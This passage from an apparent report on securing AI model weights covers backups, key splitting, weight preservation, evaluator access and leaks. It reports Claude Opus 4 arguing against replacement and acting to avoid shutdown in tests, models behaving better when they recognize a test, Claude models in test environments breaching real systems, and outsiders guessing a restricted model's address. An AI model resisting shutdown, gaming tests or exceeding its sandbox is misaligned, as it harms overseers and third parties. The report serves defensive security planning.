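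Disabling a key is a limited way to revoke access to a model. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the expected result is that the model fails to start. A replica that is already running would presumably keep answering until its next restart. A customer that expected to lose access could also disconnect the key manager before the revocation order arrived.

The expiring permissions suggested for foreign sites could help, though they would have to last much longer than ten minutes. If each lasted 60 days and a courier brought a new one every 30, one lost delivery wouldn't interrupt service, and a customer that broke the contract could use the model for at most 60 more days. The sealed software would need a clock that the customer couldn't turn back.

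Nvidia's documents show how the parts of its architecture should work together and how to test them, but not that the design has resisted a determined owner, though Nvidia calls it "proven". The lack of protection against physical attacks matters more here than in a rented data center, because the customer owns the building and may have years to attack the hardware. The research talk *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes that Nvidia's protection secures bulk data but not always the information around it. In one case, the commands between processor and accelerator were encrypted, but not the records that organize them. It adds that Nvidia's proprietary components still make independent analysis difficult.

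The tested example is also small for a frontier model. Each server has eight 96 GB accelerators, or 768 GB of memory in total, which can't hold even the 1 TB version of the illustrative model. Nvidia supports larger servers, but a developer should ask for tests on the exact hardware it will use.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Expiring permissions protect a developer from a dishonest customer, but they also let the developer cut off a customer it disagrees with. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why a government might refuse to accept them.

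In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the Department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or compel it to supply Claude without those bans, but Anthropic refused to drop them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Department formally applied the label on March 3 and three days later ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

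Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that two courts heard the dispute because the Department had relied on two different laws. In California, the government's main technical argument rested on a four-page memorandum, which claimed that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside national security systems. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic, citing the company's public criticism. On August 27, the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech.

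The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. In April, it had asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them. A closed network prevents a developer from reaching a model after delivery, but the developer has already decided how to train it and can change its behavior with each update. A customer can test for unwanted behavior but can't rule it out by inspecting the weights.

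At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the supply-risk label 2–1 on September 25, with Katsas in the majority. The majority accepted that a developer's ability to influence its models can itself be a security risk.

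The government's concern is reasonable. A military that depends on a model needs to know the model will work during an operation, and Anthropic had strong views about which operations its model should support. However, every closed model has a developer that trains and updates it, so the same reasoning could apply to any of them. The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage, since it had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and kept negotiating a contract after announcing the ban.

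Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

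### Separating protection from control

Encryption and attestation protect the weights from copying by keeping them secret, and neither requires a remote switch that would let the developer interrupt the customer's work. Filters, usage reports and expiring permissions give the developer influence over how the customer uses the model. A contract can deal with these controls separately from the protections against copying.

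A defense ministry could accept sealed machines but insist on permissions that last for the whole contract. It could also keep the right to test and approve every update and to continue running the old version. The developer then couldn't stop the model during an operation, but it also couldn't cut off a site that spies had penetrated. A compromise would be to require approval from both sides, or from an independent party, to disable a key early.

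How much a developer can concede depends on the model. If theft of the weights would be a disaster, the developer should not give up revocation for a sale. It could instead offer an older model, whose loss would matter less.

### Checks for the contract and the site

Both sides need to settle the following points before any weights leave the developer.

| Stage | What the contract should fix | What to test or record |
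|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Who carries the drive, who receives it, and which copies the customer may make | The file's fingerprint on arrival; a separate route for the key |
| Updates | Who approves them, how urgent ones arrive, and how long an old version may run | A trial update, a trial rollback, and refusal of a retired version |
| Incidents | A deadline in hours, and which events count | A joint rehearsal, including a missing drive |
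| End of use | Who destroys what, by when, and in front of which witness | Key destruction, a failed restart, and a count of all drives and backups |

The developer should test the system with a harmless key before delivering the real one. Besides the test with altered software described earlier, Nvidia's list of tests includes turning off the accelerator's protection and using expired verification data. It doesn't cover physical entry or copying files to a drive, so the developer should add its own tests for those.

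NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for keeping the values needed to return to an earlier version of the sealed machine. This helps when an update fails, but the earlier version may have a known security flaw, so the contract should set a date after which the key manager stops accepting that version.

The customer needs a legal way to report incidents at the site to the developer. If the details of a break-in are classified, the customer may be unable to share them with anyone at the developer who lacks a clearance. The developer should have several cleared employees who can receive a report, and an agreed unclassified message, such as "assume the weights are lost", that they can pass to the rest of the company.

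A classified site may not let a drive leave once staff have connected it to the network, so staff often have to destroy the weights on site instead of returning them. A cleared witness from the developer can watch staff destroy the keys, switch off every replica and shred the drives, and can compare the drives' serial numbers with the delivery record. Staff also need to search backups separately, because an ordinary backup job could have preserved the weights file. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists backup of storage and whole virtual machines among the approved services.

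If the weights were decrypted only in protected memory and the key never left its hardware, destroying the key makes any remaining backups useless. If administrators could ever read the decrypted file, as they may on an ordinary supercomputer, a witness to the deletion can confirm only that the listed copies are gone. The developer should then record that the site may have a permanent copy, and consider this before sending a newer model.

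## Keeping weights recoverable without adding easy targets

A backup protects weights against fire, mistakes, sabotage and extortion, but it also gives thieves another copy to steal. A RAND guide to AI security advises developers to back up weights regularly in secure locations, while RAND's study of weight theft advises them to keep few copies. Developers can follow both recommendations by keeping a few encrypted backups and storing the keys elsewhere.

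*Threat Model*, a page of the draft SL5 standard, lists integrity (nobody has altered the weights) and availability (the developer can still use them) as security objectives alongside confidentiality. According to the page, hostile governments are likely to want models that can automate AI research, or to want to keep rivals from having them. A government that failed to steal such a model might try to destroy it.

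If criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, the company can restore the files itself from a backup. But backups don't help if the criminals have copied the weights and threaten to publish them.

### Recovery copies and archives

The illustrative fleet has 6,250 live replicas and 60 files in regional stores, so a fire in one building can't destroy the model, but a single bad command could if the same administrator accounts control all 20 regional stores. The developer therefore needs a recovery copy that those accounts can't change or delete, and that is quick to use. Reloading one region's store, which holds the model in three formats totaling 7 TB, takes about an hour and a half over a 10-gigabit link.

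An archive keeps a model for years after the developer stops serving it. Nobody needs the archived copy within hours, so it can be much harder to reach.

| | Recovery copy | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Restarting the service | Research, investigations, bringing back a retired model |
| Connection | Online, under separate administrators | None |
| Time to restore | Hours | Days or weeks |
| Who releases the key | The key service, to approved machines | Several people together |
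| How long it lasts | As long as the developer serves the model | Years |
| Likely failure | An intruder reaches it over the network | Staff lose the key or can no longer run the file |

If a developer used one copy for both purposes, it would have to leave every retired model online.

### Making an archive

A developer could archive a model in seven steps:

1. Choose what to keep. The final 16-bit weights are enough, because software can make the quantized versions again. The weights are useless without the model's architecture, settings and tokenizer (the program that turns text into token numbers), so those belong in the archive too.
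2. Encrypt the file before it leaves the guarded machines, with a different key for each model. One stolen key then exposes only one model.
3. Write the encrypted file to drives, disconnect them and store them in two or three distant places with different staff.
4. Keep the keys away from the drives. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from government security agencies, recommends a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys.
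5. Test that the archive can be restored.
6. Record every visit to a drive and every use of a key. Staff may open an archive only once or twice a year, so any other access should raise an alarm.
7. Destroy what the developer no longer needs, including its keys.

Each drive holds a new copy of the full weights, so it needs an entry in the register and the same approval as any other copy. Training checkpoints follow their own retention rule.

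The same guidance recommends backups that nobody can change and the ability to delete models and keys irretrievably. Encrypted backups can meet both recommendations, as with write-once checkpoints, because destroying the key makes the data unreadable.

### Splitting the key

If one person holds the only key to an archive and loses that key, the developer loses the model. Giving copies of the key to five people solves that problem but gives a thief five chances to steal it. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can split the key into five shares so that any three can rebuild it.

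The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7. Software picks a random parabola that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as:

**y = 7 + 2x + 3x²**

The five holders receive the parabola's values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The first three holders can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7, and any other three can do a similar calculation. Two holders can't recover it, because for every possible key, some parabola passes through their two points. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

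Suppose each share has a 5 percent chance of being lost, independently of the others. The holders lose the key only if at least three shares disappear:

**10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%**

A thief needs three shares too, so if each share has a 5 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets the key is also 0.12 percent. With a single key, both risks would be 5 percent.

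| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One key with one holder | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders, each with the whole key | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| Any three of five shares | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five shares needed | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

These figures are too optimistic if one event can affect several shares. All five holders might work in the same office, keep their shares on the same model of device, or report to one executive who can order them to cooperate. A 1 percent chance of an event that destroys all five shares raises the chance of losing the key from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. The developer should choose holders in different places and departments and give them different kinds of storage.

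When people who hold shares of the key leave, the developer can issue new shares of the same key, but three former holders who kept their old shares could still rebuild it. Re-encrypting the archive with a new key makes the old shares useless, unless someone has kept a drive encrypted with the old key.

The key shares also have to be combined on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can read the whole key. The machine should be offline, run only reviewed software and erase the key afterward.

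Splitting a key doesn't help if someone can get the whole key another way. RAND is particularly worried about "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations or legal departments reach every encryption key in an emergency. This access bypasses many other defenses, and some of the people who have it know little about technology.

RAND's list for SL5 bars alternative access and key retrieval systems, and a split spare key would probably count as one. A developer at that level could instead keep a second copy in another isolated site under a separate key, and accept that losing both keys means losing the model. Getting the copy there would also be hard, because RAND limits the data leaving a completely isolated network to 50 GB a month, and 4 TB would take 80 months at that rate. RAND exempts weights that leave through a specialized hardware module, but such modules still need development.

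### Testing that a backup works

Staff often discover that a backup is unusable only when they need it. A drive may have decayed, or the serving software may no longer run on current chips. A full test restores the weights to one replica inside the guarded zone and runs a fixed set of questions. It then compares the scores, rather than the exact answers, with those from release day. The test creates a readable copy of the weights, which staff should erase as soon as they finish.

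Key holders' shares need testing as well. Each holder can check their share against a fingerprint recorded when the software created the share, without bringing the shares together. When a full test requires the key, the developer can vary which holders take part, so that two tests with three holders each cover all five shares.

### Checking that nobody has altered the copy

If a developer has no backup, its service stays down. If it restores a backup that an attacker has altered, it may serve a model with hidden harmful behavior to every customer. Staff are also least likely to check it carefully when they are hurrying to end an outage.

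The main check is to compare the file's fingerprint with the one recorded at release. That record has to be kept apart from the file, because an attacker who can change the file could also replace a fingerprint stored beside it. A common type of fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so staff can print it as 64 characters and keep paper copies in several safes.

One damaged bit changes the whole fingerprint, so a slightly decayed drive would look the same as a sabotaged one. The developer can avoid this by dividing the 4 TB file into 1,000 blocks of 4 GB and recording a fingerprint for each. If a block doesn't match its fingerprint, staff can replace it with a copy from another drive and check it again.

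The software needs the same protection, since altered serving software could leak or change an intact model. RAND asks developers at SL3 to keep a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of all security-related software, and to frequently compare the software in use with it. Fingerprints can't show that the original was sound, so the developer should also repeat its safety tests before returning an old model to service.

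### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

Some developers face pressure to keep retired models indefinitely. On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model that has significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gave four reasons:

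- **Safety.** In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and sometimes behaved in worrying ways when it had no other means of avoiding shutdown. Anthropic hopes that less final retirements will give models less cause for such behavior.
- **Users.** Some people find a particular model especially useful or appealing, even after better ones appear.
- **Research.** Scientists can learn more about old models by comparing them with newer ones.
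- **Model welfare.** Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason.

The company also interviews models before retiring them and stores the transcripts with the weights. It called preservation a small, low-cost step, and the storage is cheap. Anthropic retired at least seven models between January and August 2026. If each were as large as the illustrative model, together they would take up 28 TB, as much as one full training checkpoint.

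Protecting the archived weights is a greater burden than the cost of storing them suggests. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights covers models with significant internal use, which may include some too dangerous to release. Anthropic would have to protect those for as long as it exists. The announcement doesn't describe how the company protects its archives or who would receive them if it closed. A bankruptcy court might treat the weights as an asset to sell, so the developer should decide in advance who may take custody and which models it would destroy.

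Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its app and, on request, to developers. It did not promise the same for other models, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. In late November, Anthropic repeated the preservation commitment in *Model deprecations* and said it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

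For security purposes, Opus 3 is a deployed model rather than an archived one, because its weights still have to be on serving machines. Those machines need the usual access controls and limits on outbound data.

Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and that retiring them can harm alignment. An offline archive would not meet that objection, because the models would still be retired, but it would keep the option of restoring them later.

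### What other developers have promised

Anthropic appears to be the only major closed developer with a standing commitment to preserve model weights. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (November 2025) that the commitment went beyond anything at other AI companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, a 2026 survey of what happens to retired models, mentions such a promise only from Anthropic.

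OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a narrower promise that covers one model and sets no terms. When the company retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, he said it would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, according to LatestLY.

Users of a later model, GPT-4o, have asked for more. OpenAI (2026) removed the model from ChatGPT in February but initially left it available to developers. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI in July to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October 11. The coalition argued that the model was safe to publish because OpenAI had rated its cyber, biological and autonomy risks as low in August 2024, but those ratings predate the March 2025 version.

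Publishing weights would preserve a model without any archive, since other people would keep copies. *Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition, points out that xAI published the weights of two older Grok models in 2024 and 2025. But a developer can't take the weights back if someone later finds a dangerous use for the model.

### When an old model needs less protection

As with a model leaving the hardened sites, the developer can lower an archive's security level once new tests show that open models match or exceed the archived model in every dangerous ability.

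Even then, the developer has reasons to keep some protection. The weights may reveal how it designs its models, or contain private information from the training data. Attackers might also study an old model to find weaknesses that its successors share. Lowering protection saves little money when the weights are stored on a few encrypted drives in a vault, so it matters mainly for models the developer wants to serve again or give to researchers.

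### The case for deletion

Deleting a copy is the only complete protection against its future theft. Encryption may weaken over decades, and a company can't be sure who will run its vaults in 20 years. The case for deletion is strongest for versions that are dangerous and have little lasting value, such as a test model trained on hacking techniques.

However, deleting the last copy destroys evidence. According to 量子位, families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven lawsuits filed that November alleged that GPT-4o emotionally manipulated users. People investigating such claims may want to run the exact model involved, and a court may order the developer to keep it. If someone has stolen a model, the developer needs its own copy to find out what the thief can do with it.

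A developer that decides to delete a model has to find every copy, including those on its partners' machines. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock, and Google does the same for its Claude service, so either may still be running a model that Anthropic has retired. Once the last replica has stopped, staff can destroy the recovery copies, the archive drives and the key. Destroying three of the five key shares is enough in principle to make the key unrecoverable, but destroying all five is safer because someone may have secretly copied one or two.

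## Giving testers and partners access before release

Before releasing a model, a developer usually lets some outsiders use it. Government institutes and nonprofit evaluators look for dangerous abilities, contractors build and run tests, and selected customers try the model on their own work. Most need only the model's answers, but some need to retrain it or look inside it, which brings them closer to the weights.

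### Six forms of access

The table runs roughly from the lowest risk to the weights to the highest.

| Form of access | What a tester can learn | What a thief could take |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | What the product can do and how well its safeguards hold | Answers, which could train a student model |
| Queries with safeguards removed | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | Dangerous help, such as working attack code |
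| Fine-tuning | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out | Use of an altered version, or the weights if the training service has a flaw |
| View of internal activity | Whether the model recognizes a test or hides its reasoning | Parts of the weights, calculated from activations |
| Work on the developer's premises | How the company trains, monitors and uses the model | Training methods and other secrets |
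| Copy of the weights | Anything the tester has the hardware to study | The whole model, permanently |

Someone working on site may have no more access to the weights than a remote tester, but can overhear conversations about how the company trains its models.

"Safeguards removed" can mean two things. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude ran without the usual filters and monitoring but kept its safety training. Other tests use the versions without refusals described earlier, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". The access agreement should specify which kind of access the tester gets.

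Activations can reveal weights because each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and someone who records enough inputs and outputs can solve for that matrix. For a matrix with 16,000 rows and columns, 16,000 different tokens would be enough in principle. The recordings would take up about 1 GB, twice the size of the matrix, so this method is slower than copying the file. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, a tester would need about 22 years to reconstruct the 4 TB model. A limit on outgoing data therefore also protects against this method, provided it covers the tester's results.

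The developer can end the first five forms of access by disabling an account or escorting someone out, but it can't take back a copy of the weights.

### Two leaks from partners who received files

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the online forum 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which took up 130 GB at 16 bits each and could fit on a home computer's disk. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already spread them widely. Within another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that could run a 4-bit version of the smallest model on a laptop.

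Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an overenthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The file was a quantized version with a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy to its recipient. Giving each partner a copy with a different watermark may deter leaks, but it can't recover weights that have already leaked.

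Neither leaked model was its company's most valuable secret. Meta had offered LLaMA to a large group of researchers, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its old model quite openly. A developer would presumably choose the recipients of a frontier model more carefully. Still, in both cases one recipient was enough to make the weights public, and every additional partner with a copy is another possible source of a leak.

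### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, outsiders used one of Anthropic's most restricted models without permission. Nobody has reported that they stole its weights.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and had written working attacks. Anthropic therefore withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company offered access for defensive work to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organizations.

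A handful of people in a private online forum gained access that same day, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later. The group, which met in a Discord channel for finding out about unreleased models, showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that member's access and guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, which it knew from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training work. The system should have refused access even with the correct address. The group's success suggests that the contractor's account, or the environment around it, could reach more models than the work required.

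Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. The group said it acted out of curiosity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access on April 23. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* described the investigation as still open and the vendor as unidentified. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome.

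The protections around the weights, such as encryption and outbound limits, would not have stopped this, because the model was answering requests as designed. The possible harm was misuse, and to a lesser extent distillation. If the group had run the model continuously at 100 tokens per second for two weeks, it would have collected about 120 million tokens, around 1 percent of the 10-billion-token training set in the earlier example.

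David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports this. If 2,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing their access, the chance that at least one does is 86 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). Lindner also thought China must already have gained access, but the only evidence he gave was how easily the group had gained it.

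### What government institutes receive

The US and UK governments each have an institute that tests frontier models before release. The UK's is the AI Security Institute, and the US one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with both and with independent groups. It said outside assessors "were provided" early checkpoints and final candidates of its o3 model. For GPT-5, OpenAI described this as "secure access to early model checkpoints". That wording fits remote queries better than a transfer of files, but OpenAI did not explicitly rule out a transfer. Neither institute appears to have said publicly that it has received the weights of a closed model for testing. (Some government laboratories hold weights in order to use a model, which is a separate arrangement.)

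A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order says it does not require licensing, but argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. OpenAI, for example, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

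It is unknown whether "access" under the Trump administration's AI testing framework means queries, fine-tuning or a copy of the weights. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A developer asked for a copy of the weights should treat the government's test site like any other installation outside its control. Sending only the model's answers would leave the developer with far less to protect.

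### What independent evaluators receive

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has gained deeper access over the past year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In October it began working inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment. Anthropic calls their access "employee-like", but that does not necessarily include the weights, since the company's plans removed most employees' standing access to them.

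Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups on November 16. The agreements' terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Main task | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers |
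| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Answers from checkpoints, training and test records |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six will stay at OpenAI for four months. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, on devices OpenAI provides. The detailed terms in Transluce's post do not include a copy of the weights. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's general statement, which lists "model checkpoints" among the resources assessors may use. For METR, OpenAI specifies "sampling" checkpoints, which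 means prompting them for answers. It is less clear how Goodfire will access the models' internals, but OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure environment on its own premises.

### Why evaluators want to see more

For years, outside testers usually got the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this access is too late and too shallow. Developers use models internally long before release, so a misaligned one could do harm before any outsider tests it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which outsiders can't judge from the model's answers. Finally, models can recognize a test and behave better during it.

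Apollo Research points to the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July. That problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. For the same reason, the June framework's 30 days before release may also be too late. Thirty days is shorter than both Transluce's six weeks and Apollo Research's four months.

Developers accept part of this argument. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. But the company won't publish everything, because some information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

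In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

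OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and it calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the program, because no one forced OpenAI to do anything.

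Little of this dispute concerns the weights. Evaluators mostly ask to query checkpoints, see training records and talk to staff, and they do not need a copy of the weights for any of this. Anthropic said it made its redactions to keep information from competitors. A developer can therefore give evaluators much deeper access without weakening the protection of its weights, but it has to trust more people with its methods.

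### Evaluators are targets too

An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target, because one break-in could expose them all. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems this year. In March, attackers stole a key for querying public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near-misses and spent more on security.

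METR's published precautions, as of February, suit any organization that tests unreleased models (METR, 2026). METR gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see its answers. Staff log in with physical security keys, mostly from approved devices. Software monitors the logs, and alerts unresolved after 12 hours go to someone more senior. METR also records slips, including subtle ones. For example, a researcher who tells a friend that METR does not have access to one model may reveal by elimination which one it does have.

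A model being tested can also damage outside systems. The three intrusions by Claude models mentioned earlier began in test environments that Irregular had built for Anthropic. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the companies. In one case Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic found the intrusions in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, though the earliest intrusion dated from April. OpenAI described a similar accident, which Irregular also investigated.

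No weights left Anthropic in these cases, but a partner that overlooks an open internet connection for three months would not be a safe place to store them. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

### Testing without handing over the file

A developer can bring testers into a secure room on its premises. They use its computers, can't copy data to their own, and show their notes to a reviewer before leaving. This works well for reading source code or a model's raw reasoning. But the developer may be able to watch every test, and could then train its next model to do well on the same questions. The reviewer could also use security as an excuse to remove embarrassing findings. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this second problem. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is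 unfavorable, and Apollo Research may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Embedding evaluators for months lets them follow a training run and ask staff about surprising results, but it also makes them insiders, with the risks that brings. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security problems, which is sensible but gives the company a say in who assesses it. Embedded evaluators can do most of their work without joining the few people who can copy weights. If they need something from inside the model, an employee with access can run the necessary program for them.

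Payment may also make evaluators less independent. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see. A firm with that much at stake in a partnership may find it harder to publish a damaging result.

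Remote tools expose the weights the least. A tester submits a program and gets back only results of limited size, much as the developer's own engineers do through the interface described earlier. The same tools can support fine-tuning, as long as the retrained version stays on the developer's machines.

The tester has to know that the test program ran on the right model, because a developer could substitute a safer one. An attestation that includes the fingerprint of the weights file would help, and the tester can later compare that fingerprint with the released model's. Confidential computing could also hide the test questions from the developer, much as it hides weights from a cloud company. But someone has to check that the tester's program doesn't leak weights, which is hard if the program is secret. One compromise is to let the developer inspect the program but keep the questions encrypted.

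Remote tools are slow when an unexpected result calls for follow-up. If reviewing each new program takes one working day, 20 rounds of follow-up take four weeks, nearly the whole 30-day window in the June framework. The developer can shorten this by approving common operations in advance, such as running questions through the model, fine-tuning on supplied examples and summarizing activations. Only programs that do something new would then need individual review.

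Most partners could reasonably be limited to ordinary queries. Testers who need to fine-tune the model or study its internal activity could use remote tools, and evaluators embedded in the company could examine questions about the company itself. Giving testers a copy of the weights would be justified only if a test couldn't run on the developer's machines, for example because it used classified information about weapons. Even then, the developer could bring a sealed machine to the classified site and take part in destroying the copy afterward.

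### Anthropic's proposal on embedded evaluators

Anthropic plans to publish a policy proposal on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators. It added this goal to its safety roadmap on October 19, with a deadline of December 15, 2026, and still listed it as a target in late November. The proposal is to cover how evaluators are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence, and to draw on Anthropic's experience with them.

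Those topics do not include how evaluators should protect what they see. Without a common standard, each developer has to inspect each evaluator separately, and a small nonprofit may have to meet several different sets of requirements. A shared minimum standard, with one independent audit that every developer accepts, would cost evaluators less and could give smaller groups a chance to qualify.

### Granting, watching and ending access

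A developer can use the following checks for evaluators, contractors and early customers.

| Stage | What to do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Granting | Choose the least exposed form of access that can answer the question | Require a written reason for anything beyond queries |
| Granting | Give each person a separate account, a security key and an end date | Compare the accounts with the list of approved people |
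| Granting | Refuse every account that lacks explicit permission for that model | Try the model's address from another partner's account |
| Granting | Inspect the partner's test environment | Try to reach the internet from inside it before the first run |
| Watching | Compare requests with the agreed test plan | Investigate new devices, unusual hours and excess use |
| Watching | Set up decoy addresses for models that don't exist | Confirm that a request to one raises an alarm |
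| Watching | Set a deadline in hours for reporting incidents | Rehearse a stolen account with the partner |
| Ending | Disable accounts when the work ends or a person changes jobs | Try the old logins |
| Ending | Delete retrained versions and saved activations | Search the storage for versions missing from the register |
| Ending | Destroy any copy of the weights and its keys in front of a witness | Count the drives, and record that a hidden copy may remain |

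The decoy addresses would have suited the Mythos case, because people who guess a model's address from a naming pattern are likely to try several wrong ones first. An alarm on the first wrong guess could have alerted Anthropic two weeks before Bloomberg's report.

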